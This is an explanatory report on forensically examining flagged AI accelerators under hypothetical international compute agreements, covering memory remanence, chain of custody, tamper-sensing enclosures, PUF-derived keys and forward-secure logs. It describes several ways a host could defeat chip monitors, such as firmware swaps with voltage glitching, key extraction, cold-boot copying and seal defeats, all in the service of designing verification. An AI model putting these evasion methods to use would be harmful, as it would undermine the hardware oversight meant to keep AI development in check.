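# Forensic examination of flagged AI chips without exposing model secrets

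## What a flagged chip holds and what the examiners need to know

When monitoring equipment raises a suspicion about an AI chip, a forensic examination tries to establish what somebody did to the chip and what ran on it. This is part of the wider study of how states could check that others are keeping agreements on artificial intelligence. Most proposals for such agreements focus on hardware. Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic and sold with their own fast memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating them: training on that scale uses so much power that it is hard to hide, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and the amount of computation roughly indicates what a model can do.

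Suppose an agreement puts a monitor on every accelerator to record the chip's activity and the state of its enclosure. Eventually one of the monitors will record something odd, and that chip becomes a flagged chip. The host is the state or company that owns and runs the chip, and the challenger is the party that demands an explanation. Many papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier" instead. Even an innocent host does not want a rival's engineers reading the memory of a machine that may hold part of its most valuable model.

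### The accelerator and its board

An "AI chip" is a board with several components, which differ in what they store and whether they keep it when the power goes off.

| Part | What it stores | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| Processor die | Numbers in the middle of a calculation; activity counters | Lost |
| High-bandwidth memory | Weights, training state, users' queries in progress | Lost, though not instantly |
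| Firmware storage | Low-level code for the board's components | Kept |
| One-time fuses | The chip's identity and private key | Kept permanently |
| Management controller | Temperature and power readings, an event log, its own firmware | Log and firmware kept, live readings lost |
| Monitor | Record of activity and enclosure state, a signing key | Depends on the design |

The processor die is the silicon that does the arithmetic. On Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, it has 80 billion transistors. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside it in the same package. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes this memory as where a workload keeps its state, including the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The memory's contents can change very fast. A recent network card can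 read the memory directly and move 100 GB a second, so it could copy out 288 GB in about three seconds. The memory is therefore good evidence of what the chip is doing now, but poor evidence of what it did last night.

Firmware, the low-level code that runs the board's components, remains stored when the power is off. So does the number in the fuses, tiny links on the die that the factory permanently blows. Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100, according to *nvidia hopper h100*, a page by Edgeless Systems, which sells software for protected computing. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, which it can sign with the key so that an outsider can check which firmware is running. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations also have a small security processor, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor)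 and Secure Boot*. It starts from read-only memory and must establish a chain of trust before any other firmware may run.

A person with the board on a workbench can attack these checks. The most common method, Petrie and Aarne write, is to replace the firmware and then disturb the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature, so that a chip without protection against such glitches accepts the wrong code. An attacker can also try to extract the private key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracts it can forge the reports.

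The management controller is a small, separate computer that tracks power and temperature and lets staff administer the board remotely. Petrie and Aarne note that it lies off the main data path, which may make it easier for an attacker to feed it false readings.

Chip makers already sell every part in the table except the monitor. Petrie and Aarne call their version a guarantee processor and consider putting it on the die, on a plug-in card, or in place of the network card or the management controller. Nvidia's chips already count their own operations and memory accesses, but Ansari thinks these counters are the weakest basis for monitoring a hostile host, because firmware can reach them and they were designed for debugging.

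Most of the host's secrets sit in memory that needs power, while most traces of tampering sit in permanent storage or in the physical material of the board. Examiners could therefore learn a good deal about whether someone had opened or altered a board with the power off, at little risk to the weights, though finding out what ran on it is harder.

A flagged chip may also share a board with other chips. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 accelerators, and each board carries two of them and an ordinary processor. Anyone who removes a single flagged chip from such a rack will probably take an unflagged one with it.

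### The secrets

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses confidentiality to mean, above all, protecting models, data and code from theft. These differ greatly in size, which affects how well an examination can protect them. Two trillion one-byte weights come to 16 trillion bits. The training recipe (the data mix, settings and techniques) might fit in a few pages, perhaps 100,000 bits. A rule that lets only a few thousand bits leave the examination room protects the weights almost perfectly, but it protects the recipe much less, because a well-chosen question can reveal the one setting a rival lacks.

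Training data is bulky, and a single chip holds only the batch of it being processed. The chip may also hold customers' queries, which are the customers' secrets rather than the host's. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm amodo says a verification scheme should withhold all of these, as well as developers' evaluation test sets and unrelated infrastructure details.

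A host's pattern of workloads is a less obvious secret. Times and power readings alone can show when the host trains, how long its runs last, how often they fail and how busy its service is at night. The monitor's own log contains a lot of this information, and an examiner can learn it without reading any model weights.

Finally, the chip contains its maker's design, which may belong to neither party. Accelerator designs are generally proprietary, and makers of protective enclosures are even more secretive. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how the best commercial enclosures resist tampering, since vendors rely partly on attackers not knowing. A thorough examination of an enclosure would teach the examiners how to defeat the next one. If the challenger's own companies made the chip, the host has no particular reason to care about protecting its design.

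### Host and challenger

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst about both sides. The host is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules, and the challenger is another such bloc that wants to steal weights, code and training data. A challenger who can raise a flag at will can also choose which chips to examine, which makes flags an easy excuse for espionage.

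Cankaya does not expect the host to cheat openly, however. The assumption, which comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, is that a party to an agreement wants its cheating to stay hidden. Such a host holds back if

p × C > G,

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of exposure and G the expected gain. This makes the inspectors' job much easier. Suppose the host tampers with 100 chips out of 10,000, and inspectors examine 100 at random. They have about a 64% chance of hitting at least one, and the host has to survive every such check. The assumption could fail for a host that expects cheating to win it a decisive advantage, because exposure would then cost it little. Cankaya also concedes that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica and use only the attacks that work.

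The bigger problem is that inspectors who find a tampered chip see only a mismatch, which Cankaya says could come from an evasion attempt, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the checking software. A host that can always blame a malfunction is harder to deter, but the agreement collapses if the challenger treats every bug as a treaty violation. This can be added to the inequality by multiplying p by q, the chance that an examination goes on to prove intent. Forensic examination is meant to raise q. If q is 0.1, the 64% falls to about 6%.

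Innocent faults are common enough to make this a practical worry. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. At the same rate per chip, training on 10,000 chips would be interrupted about five times a day. Few of those interruptions would look like tampering, but some might.

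Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on escalating steps of disclosure and investigation that reliably end in a finding of either technical error or malice, but leaves open what those steps should be. If a host refuses to cooperate, Baker and colleagues suggest that others could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

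### What examiners would ask

An examination may have to answer any of the following.

1. Did anyone open the enclosure?
2. Did anyone alter the monitor, its firmware or its keys?
3. Is the log complete, or are entries missing?
4. What ran on the chip during the disputed hours?
5. Was it an accident?

Examiners need to establish whether anyone altered the monitor before they rely on its log, because an altered monitor's log is worthless as evidence about the workload. An open enclosure doesn't discredit the log by itself, since a technician may have opened it for a good reason. Whether the event was an accident is the hardest of the five questions to settle from a single board, and the answer may depend on repair records or on whether other chips show the same marks.

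A serious objection to examining flagged chips is that no inspection can make a foreign chip trustworthy again. Cankaya's design treats any processor that the relying party did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspection, and depends on guards, outside measurement and redundant recalculation. If that is right, an examination can still show that a chip was tampered with, by finding a cut wire or a component that does not belong, but it cannot fully establish that a chip is sound.

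### Some cryptography

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits long. If a record reads "chip 4817, job 12, 02:00 to 08:00", changing 08:00 to 07:00 gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same string. So a challenger who received the hash last month can tell today whether the record the host produces is the original.

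A bare hash can reveal a short record. If the host runs only a hundred possible jobs, the challenger can hash all hundred versions of the record and see which one matches. A commitment prevents this. The host picks a long random number r and hands over c = H(r, m), where m is the record and H is the hash function. Without r, the challenger can't check guesses of m against c. To open the commitment later, the host reveals r and m, and the challenger recomputes c.

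The monitor computes a signature from each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed that exact record. The signature does not show that the record is true. If someone causes the sensor to give a false reading, the monitor will sign it and the signature will still pass the check.

Encryption scrambles the record so that only a holder of the right key can restore it, whereas nobody can recover data from a hash, not even the person who computed it. In Cankaya's system, the challenger holds only signed hashes, and confidential data does not leave the host's site even in encrypted form. The host keeps the originals and must produce a random selection for checking when the challenger asks.

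### One chip in ten thousand

An imaginary case will be the example throughout. A host has declared a cluster of 10,000 accelerators with 288 GB of memory each, the amount on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. At 72 per rack, they fill about 139 racks. According to the declaration, the cluster answers users' queries with a registered model of two trillion one-byte weights. At 02:00 one night, the enclosure sensor on chip 4817 records a break. For the next six hours, the chip's power draw and operation counts do not fit the declared workload, and then they return to normal.

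The model fills 2 TB, so the chip can hold at most about 14% of it. That fraction wouldn't work as a model on its own, but seven chips could hold the whole model, and a procedure that leaks one chip's memory will presumably leak the next chip's too. The share is larger for models that take up less memory. If the host has compressed the weights to half a byte each, it doubles to about 29%. The chip could hold about 71% of a model the size of Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights, at one byte each.

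Six hours on one chip is very little computation by the standards of AI agreements. At 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chip would perform about 10²⁰ operations in that time. The European Union's AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities" in models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly 90,000 times as many. So chip 4817 did not secretly train a frontier model by itself. The challenger would worry that the host was testing a way to defeat the monitor before using it on the other 9,999 chips, or that this chip was one of many running a hidden job and the only one that tripped a sensor.

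The break and the mismatch could also have an innocent explanation. A technician might have opened the case to replace a part, run diagnostics until morning, and forgotten to file the notice.

### What exists in late 2026

Accelerators already on sale have keys in fuses, signed firmware and activity counters. Enclosures that react to tampering have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices, from IBM and Private Machines, that held the top rating under the American FIPS 140 standard in April 2025. Nobody has publicly broken those four, though someone did break an older IBM model. Accelerators are harder to enclose because they give off far more heat. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still lists a tamper-resistant accelerator module as a suggested project.

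Other parts are prototypes or plans. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements of an accelerator. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a device that commits to all data crossing a data centre's boundary. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Seals and round-the-clock cameras could be borrowed from nuclear monitoring with fairly little change, although some Cold War seals were apparently defeated.

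Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. A mechanism for counting operations inside the chip, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, finding that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, though others would need major investment. Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese, European and other researchers, still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need further research and testing.

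No agreement publicly known to be in force provides for examining a flagged chip. The closest diplomacy is between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A week later neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).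 These reports don't mention inspectors or access to hardware.

Proposed international agreements go further than diplomats have. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight of them into categories. Six include challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a suspect site, and three include re-running declared workloads to see whether the results match. None of the categories covers examining a single suspect chip, although they are broad enough that a proposal could mention it in passing.

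## Removing the chip and preserving the evidence

Before anyone can examine chip 4817, the host and the challenger have to decide whether to switch it off. Switching it off would protect the part of the host's model in its memory, but it would also destroy any data left there by whatever ran during the disputed six hours, which is the most direct evidence of the workload.

### How long memory keeps its contents

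High-bandwidth memory is a kind of dynamic memory, or DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the hardware rewrites every cell many times a second. A power cut stops the rewriting, but the charge takes time to drain. Alex Halderman and colleagues showed in *Lest We Remember* that ordinary computer memory keeps its contents for several seconds after losing power, long enough for an attacker to restart the machine and copy them. Security researchers call this a cold boot attack.

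Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what high-bandwidth memory retains after a real power cut. The nearest test on graphics processors is about a decade old. In *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, Maurice, Neumann and colleagues wrote recognisable strings into the memory of Nvidia cards, restarted or reset the machine in various ways, and searched for the strings. With error correction off, the strings survived a restart of the operating system and a reset of the card. They never survived a hard reboot, but the team did not measure how quickly the strings disappeared.

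*ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. The team left stacks without rewriting for one, two and four seconds and counted the flipped bits. The stacks had power throughout, so the results are only a rough guide to memory that has lost power. The team's more detailed tests on ordinary DDR4 memory suggest that unrewritten cells last surprisingly well. After about a second at 65 °C, at most 34 rows in any block of 512 to 1,024 rows had lost any bits.

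Memory seems to retain data less well without power. The firmware company 3mdeb tested twelve laptop and desktop modules at about 18 °C for its *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025). Most held too little useful data to recover after about three seconds, and several lost everything immediately. One 4 GB module kept its data much longer. Only 6% of its bits had changed after 20 seconds without power, and it took two minutes to reach 50%, the level expected from random noise. A larger module from the same product line lost its contents almost immediately. The company ran each series only once, but the outlier is a good reason not to rely on an average.

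*Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) found that, across 368 low-power memory chips, the rate of lost bits rose about tenfold for every 10 °C increase in temperature. The HBM2 accelerator memory chips in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) were at about 54 °C when idle, 36 °C warmer than in 3mdeb's tests. By the tenfold rule, that difference would mean roughly 4,000 times as many early failures. The rule comes from a different kind of memory and cannot hold once most cells have failed, but it suggests that a warm accelerator loses its data within seconds.

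An attacker can cool a memory chip to preserve its data. Halderman's team sprayed one with a can of compressed air and kept 99.9% of its data for minutes at −50 °C, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023). Canada's defence research agency considered the technique for criminal investigations and concluded that it was "not a panacea", which it attributed to the laws of physics (DRDC, 2011). The technique is even harder to use on an accelerator. Makers solder graphics memory in place, according to the website of the memory attack GPUHammer, so an attacker can't move a frozen module to another computer. They would have to read the memory through the original chip, and on the error-correcting card that Maurice and colleagues tested, reloading the driver wiped the memory.

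The processor die's own working memory, static RAM, loses data faster. In *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, Hoque, Halseide and colleagues tested a small microcontroller and measured an average retention time of 24 milliseconds at room temperature, and almost no loss for up to 600 milliseconds at −25 °C. They found that chips with smaller transistors lose data sooner. Anderson's impression, in the security engineering textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, is the opposite: retention has grown as transistors have shrunk, and unpredictably even within one product line. A host should therefore not assume that a new chip will retain data for as long as the last one did.

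Values stored in the same place for years can also leave an imprint. Anderson describes a security module that had used the same master keys for some years. When it was next switched on, about 90% of the static RAM bits that had held the keys took their old values, which was enough to recover them. If high-bandwidth memory behaved the same way, 43% of one-byte weights would be recovered without error (0.9⁸), and the rest would have one or more wrong bits. There seems to be no published test of this either. A host concerned about this could move its weights to different addresses each week.

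### Whether to cut the power

In the simplest procedure, the two sides photograph the machine, disconnect its power supply, wait for the memory to lose its contents, and remove the board. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends waiting two minutes before leaving a computer unattended. Waiting ten minutes would be little trouble here and would allow for an outlier like the 4 GB module. This procedure preserves the board's permanent storage and any physical marks while exposing almost nothing of the workload. However, the host loses the use of the board, and the challenger permanently loses the memory's contents.

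An orderly shutdown lets the host's software change or delete data in permanent storage before the power goes off. Pulling the plug prevents that, though it may lose log entries that the controller had not yet written. 3mdeb found no practical difference between the two methods in how fast the memory decays, so pulling the plug is probably better, provided the monitor has its own battery.

A more careful procedure commits to the contents first.

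1. The host stops sending work to the chip, and both sides disconnect the board from the network but leave it powered.
2. A short program that both sides have inspected reads the memory in blocks and computes a commitment to each, with a fresh random number every time.
3. The challenger receives the commitments. The host copies the memory to a drive, which stays in its building under both sides' seals.
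4. They cut the power and wait as before.

Without the random numbers, two chips holding the same slice of a model would produce identical hashes, and the challenger could map how the host divides its model. Hashing is slower than copying. A program that hashes 2 GB a second would need about two and a half minutes for the whole memory.

The copy matters because a commitment is useless if the host loses the data behind it. The host might sometimes be able to recreate the data instead. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that different Nvidia cards of the same model gave bit-identical results when the software and the number of simultaneous requests were the same, except with some kinds of compressed AI models. The experiments compared outputs and intermediate values, not whole memory images, which also contain leftovers from earlier work.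 A rerun could therefore confirm the declared job but leave some blocks unexplained.

The weak point is the program that reads the memory, because a chip with altered firmware may return a clean image of the declared model while its memory holds something else. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake reads that pass through several components, and that Nvidia's protected-computing mode currently blocks direct reads by outside devices. Even a chip that hasn't been tampered with can return incomplete data. Maurice and colleagues found that the normal programming interface showed only part of the memory, while a lower-level route showed all of it. The commitment therefore records only what the chip returned, and examiners have to check the firmware before treating it as evidence of what the memory held.

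The remaining option is to keep the machine running under joint guard until the two sides agree on what to do. This preserves everything, at least if the host stops the job so that new data doesn't overwrite the old. It also leaves the weights in live memory, within reach of people with tools. *CloakLM* (2026) describes earlier work in which someone with physical access copied an accelerator's memory without disturbing the running program. Weights usually sit in large unbroken stretches of memory, which makes a stolen copy easier to piece together. Posting one guard from each side around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, more than eight full-time jobs, for a single board.

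Committing first and then cutting the power looks like the best default. Guarding the chip jointly is worthwhile only while the memory still holds the disputed job, and probably only for the minutes or hours it takes to agree on the program that will read the memory.

Chip 4817's power draw returned to normal at 08:00, so an inspector who arrives at 10:00 finds the declared model back in place. Some traces may remain, because graphics memory can keep data from earlier programs, as Bellekens, Paul and colleagues also noted in *Data remanence and digital forensic investigation for CUDA Graphics Processing Units*. But a busy server will overwrite most of them. Regular memory snapshots would help more than a fast inspector, if the agreement provided for them. At 10:00 commitments are still worth making because they take only a few minutes, but posting guards isn't worthwhile.

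### Drives beside the chip

The solid-state drives in the same machine are a bigger danger to the host than the chip's memory. They keep their data without power, and an operator usually stores a copy of the model nearby so that a server can reload it quickly. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 rack has eight drive slots. One drive could hold the whole two-terabyte model in the example, while the chip's memory holds only a seventh of it. A laboratory that received the tray with its drives still installed might receive the entire model.

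Wiping the drives first is a poor solution because it may destroy evidence, such as the program that ran at 02:00, and may not remove all the data. Anderson cites a 2005 demonstration by Sergei Skorobogatov, who recovered data from the flash memory of microcontrollers after it had been erased several times. Solid-state drives also contain a processor that spreads writes across the memory cells to even out wear, so overwriting a file doesn't necessarily overwrite the cells that held it.

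It is better to remove the drives before the board leaves. With the power off, the host and the challenger take out each drive together, record its serial number and slot, and put it in a container that both seal. The container stays in the host's building. The host then commits to the contents over a read-only connection while the challenger watches the cables but not the screen. If the drives are encrypted, the host keeps the key. If the examination later needs a file, the two sides can negotiate over that file.

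The board's own firmware storage has to go to the examiners, because it is among the first things they will want to read. The storage is small, but the host's training recipe is short enough to fit easily. The host has no good reason to keep a recipe there and could reasonably ask for a check that none is there. Both sides must hash the firmware before this check, or the host could use it to replace the code.

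### Enclosures that erase

If chip 4817 had a tamper-responsive enclosure, the break at 02:00 would have erased its keys or disabled it, and the examiners would find a blank or broken device.

Destroying secrets to keep them from an adversary is an old practice. Anderson describes naval codebooks with weights so that crews could throw them overboard, and cipher machines that lost their settings when someone opened the case. Commercial security modules first did this by running the power for the key memory through switches in the lid, so that opening it erased the keys. If an AI host's chips erase their secrets in the same way, a thief gets nothing from a stolen chip, and neither does a challenger who raises a false flag to get hold of one. Some designers want to destroy the chip itself. The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025)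 argued that destroying the processor is safer than erasing its keys, and its presenter tested small explosive charges on an Nvidia P100. In the successful tests, the charge left the die in fragments too small for easy analysis.

If opening the case makes the chip erase itself, the examiner loses the evidence. A cheating host could exploit this by running a forbidden job, cracking the case and blaming a technician. Erasure can also happen by accident. In early security modules, maintenance crews wiped the keys every time they opened the lid to change the batteries. Temperature causes the most trouble, according to Anderson, because a device that treats cold as an attack may destroy itself in an aircraft hold, where it can reach −40 °C. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. A chip being shipped to a neutral laboratory would face the same risk, so it would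 need a heated container, a charged battery and a temperature recorder.

According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure that shows tampering is enough to verify what a chip has already done. If the agreement restricts future use, the enclosure must disable the chip when someone tampers with it, because otherwise the owner could openly break the enclosure and keep using the chip. The enclosure can therefore leave the evidence intact when the agreement only requires checking past behaviour, but the host's secrets then depend on guards and on cutting the power.

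Where secrets must be protected and evidence preserved, the enclosure could erase some data and keep the rest. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for small devices that stores the weights in main memory only in encrypted form and keeps the key in registers inside the chip, never in that memory. Erasing the key makes the weights unreadable without affecting other data. An accelerator built this way could erase its workload keys within moments of the enclosure being breached and still keep the monitor's event log, encrypted so that it doesn't reveal the host's working pattern.

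If the monitor's signing key survives, whoever opened the case might extract it and forge the log. If the monitor erases the key at once, the log has no signed record of the break. The monitor could instead sign one last entry, giving the time and the sensor that detected the break, and then erase the key. The old entries could still be checked, and nobody could add new ones. This would not recover the workload, but it would prevent an erasure from passing as a power failure. The agreement could also put the burden of explaining an erasure on the host, much as it might treat a refusal to cooperate. That seems fair only if false alarms are rare.

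### Custody

Once the board leaves its slot, either side may suspect the other of altering it. The usual safeguard is a chain of custody, a record of who held the board at every moment.

Both sides should be present at the removal and record the same identifiers, which for chip 4817 are the board's serial number, close-up photographs of the package and its solder joints, and a signature. Before the chip is powered off, the challenger sends it a random number, which it signs with the private key in its fuses. The laboratory repeats the exchange when the chip arrives. If both signatures come from the same key, that is good evidence that it is the same chip, unless someone extracted the key. The photographs help to detect a substitution in that case. If the laboratory is to receive the chip as a coded sample, the identifiers are sent separately. The neighbouring accelerator is on the same board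 and goes to the laboratory too, so the two sides should treat it the same way.

Examiners can borrow sealing methods from nuclear safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material, have long used a metal seal that closes over the ends of a wire. The seal has a number on the outside and random marks on the inside, so a forger would have to copy both. The agency records the marks before issuing the seal. Inspectors later cut the wire and send the seal to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the record. Nobody can check the marks until the seal comes off, so the agency also uses fibre-optic seals whose pattern an inspector can photograph on the spot.

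No seal can be trusted completely. Roger Johnston's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years trying to defeat commercial seals and got past many of them quickly with simple tools. A seal on a lid also can't reveal a hole in the back of the box. Cankaya treats seals as a useful layer of protection but never the only one, and adds cameras, sensors and vetted guards. For transport, each party could fit its own seal, photograph both seals, and inspect every wall of the container at each handover.

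One person from each side should travel with the container as an escort, and both should understand the equipment. Anderson sharply criticizes guards who accompany a maintenance engineer without knowing what the engineer is doing, and managers who hold separate keys for safety and then give both to the engineer to save trouble. Cankaya suggests that the host may insist on inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another, and the same rule would suit an escort.

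If the truck carrying chip 4817 loses contact for forty minutes and one seal arrives with a scratch that isn't in the photographs, the damage to the finding depends on who had access to the container. If the host's people were alone with it, a clean result is very weak evidence, because they could have repaired the board or swapped it. A cut wire would still count against the host, which had no reason to add one. If the challenger's people were alone with it, a cut wire proves nothing, but a clean result still counts. If nobody knows who had access, neither result can support an accusation. The commitments the two sides exchanged before departure remain reliable in every case, because no one in the truck could have changed them.

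## Sealed tamper logs

Chip 4817 is under suspicion because of one log entry, in which the monitor recorded a broken enclosure at 02:00. Examiners need to know what could have set off the sensor and whether anyone could have altered the log since then.

### How an enclosure detects a break

The simplest sensor is a lid switch like those in early security modules. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) notes that Amazon's key-storage hardware has one. A lid switch does not detect someone drilling through the side.

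Better enclosures have a mesh in the walls, made of a thin conducting track that folds back and forth so closely that a drill would have to cut it. A circuit inside measures the track's resistance and raises an alarm when the reading passes a set limit. The circuit needs a battery because it has to run for the device's whole life, including in storage and during shipping. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) treats these meshes as the first generation of security enclosures.

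Newer meshes measure capacitance, the amount of charge that two separated conductors hold at a given voltage. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) describes a foil that wraps around an entire circuit board. Two layers of electrodes cross inside the foil to form hundreds of tiny capacitors, with a shielding layer on either side. Drilling through the foil damages some electrodes and changes the readings.

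Radio sensing can cover a whole server. A metal case reflects radio waves, so the signal between two antennas inside it depends on the position of everything in the case. Staat's team put antennas in a working Dell server, recorded the normal signal, and had a robot push needles through holes in the lid. The system reliably detected a needle 1 mm thick and 40 mm deep over ten days, despite the fans and temperature swings. In an empty metal box, it detected needles 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm.

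That design relied on attackers being unable to work out how a given intrusion would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, think a determined attacker could copy the enclosure and practise on the copy. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors whose settings change the radio pattern, so an attacker who doesn't know the current settings can't prepare a convincing imitation. The panel is also meant to reduce the radio spectrum the system needs, since the original's 7 GHz may conflict with regulations. With the full 7 GHz, the team detected a 0.3 mm needle at all 250 positions. With 20 MHz and a fixed panel, they missed it at 77% of the positions. Random panel settings brought the miss rate at the same frequency to between 36% and 70%, and the team reports that well-chosen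 settings make 20 MHz workable.

The team set its alarm threshold at the largest deviation it saw in the untouched machine, which guarantees no false alarms in the experiment but not in a data centre. If 10,000 monitors each check their enclosure once a minute for 90 days, they make about 1.3 billion checks. One false alarm per million checks would flag about 1,300 untampered chips, or 14 a day. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets larger needles go undetected.

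Little evidence shows where that trade-off lies in practice. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, found few papers that measured how much a realistic attack disturbs a board. They knew of no comprehensive study of how readings vary with the environment or between manufactured units. Researchers usually test their own sensor against their own set of attacks, so it is hard to tell which sensors are better.

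### Keys made from the enclosure

No two foils come out of the factory exactly alike, and a device in a foil enclosure can derive a secret key from the differences. Engineers call such a fingerprint a physically unclonable function, or PUF.

1. At a trusted site, the circuit measures several hundred capacitances and rounds each one to, say, eight levels, which gives three bits apiece.
2. It computes a key from these bits and stores some correction data, which need not be secret. It does not store the key.
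3. Each time the device powers up, the circuit measures the foil again, uses the correction data to undo small changes from ageing, heat or humidity, and recomputes the key.
4. The device uses that key to decrypt its other secrets, such as the monitor's signing key.

A hole in the foil spoils too many of the measurements, so the device computes the wrong key and can't decrypt anything. The protection needs no battery and works even if the attacker drills while the power is off.

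Maringer and Hiller calculate that a practical foil needs at least 459 capacitors at three bits each, or 1,377 raw bits, for 128-bit security. The bits beyond the 128-bit key have to make up for measurement noise and for an attacker who destroys part of the foil and reads the rest. Maringer and Hiller also show that one existing design must either leak part of its secret through the correction data or be insecure in some other way.

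Designers aim for a device to compute the wrong key by accident less than once in a million attempts or, under a stricter target, once in a billion. If 10,000 accelerators restart once a day for 90 days, they compute their keys 900,000 times. The looser target allows about one untampered chip to lose its secrets in that period, and the stricter one makes even a single loss unlikely.

Petrie and Aarne point out that computing the key may take seconds, while an attack can finish much faster, so an enclosure probably needs live sensors too. The key also passes through wires and registers while the device uses it. An attacker with a fine enough probe might read it there, unless the layout forces them to destroy the foil first.

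Examiners can check the enclosure by having the monitor sign a fresh random number with a key that depends on the foil. A valid signature means the foil is probably intact. If the monitor can't produce one, either someone has damaged the enclosure or the device has failed, and the examiners have to find out which.

### Heat and repairs

Accelerators give off far more heat (up to 1,200 W for Nvidia's B200) than the small devices these enclosures protect. A mesh between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Otherwise the enclosure must also contain the cooler and let heat out through its wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, with a radio sensor to check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its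 heat to a second loop outside. Both designs are sketches, and nobody seems to have built either for an accelerator.

Staat and colleagues note that nobody can reseal a security mesh after opening it, whereas a radio system can take a new reference measurement after a repair. If the host does the repairs, though, it could add a component, and the new reference would include it. Both sides should therefore attend the new measurement, and the monitor should log it.

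A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, is easier to design and cool, but it has to stay shut for longer than its contents are likely to keep working. At the interruption rate Meta reported for training Llama 3, a rack of 72 accelerators would have a problem about every 26 days, though many of those problems presumably need only a restart. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding spare accelerators and leaving the broken ones in place.

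### A log that a thief cannot rewrite

The classic design for the log comes from a 1998 paper by Schneier and Kelsey. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a way to protect the entries a machine has already written if an attacker later captures it. The machine starts with a secret authentication key, A₀, which it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. To write entry number j, with data D and a label W for the type of entry, the machine does the following.

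1. It derives an encryption key from the label and the current key, K = H(W, A_j), where H is a hash function, and encrypts D with it.
2. It links the entry to the one before by computing Y_j = H(Y_{j−1}, encrypted D, W).
3. It computes a tag Z_j from Y_j and A_j. Only someone who knows A_j can make or check this tag.
4. It replaces the key with A_{j+1} = H(A_j) and erases A_j and K.

Because of the second step, changing any entry changes every later Y. The fourth step stops a thief from recomputing all of those values, because nobody can run a hash function backwards to recover an old key.

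Someone who captures chip 4817's monitor just after it has logged the break finds only the next key. If they delete the entry about the break and keep writing, the next entry sits one place too early, and its tag doesn't match the key for that position. They therefore can't produce a valid log that omits the break, though they can destroy the log.

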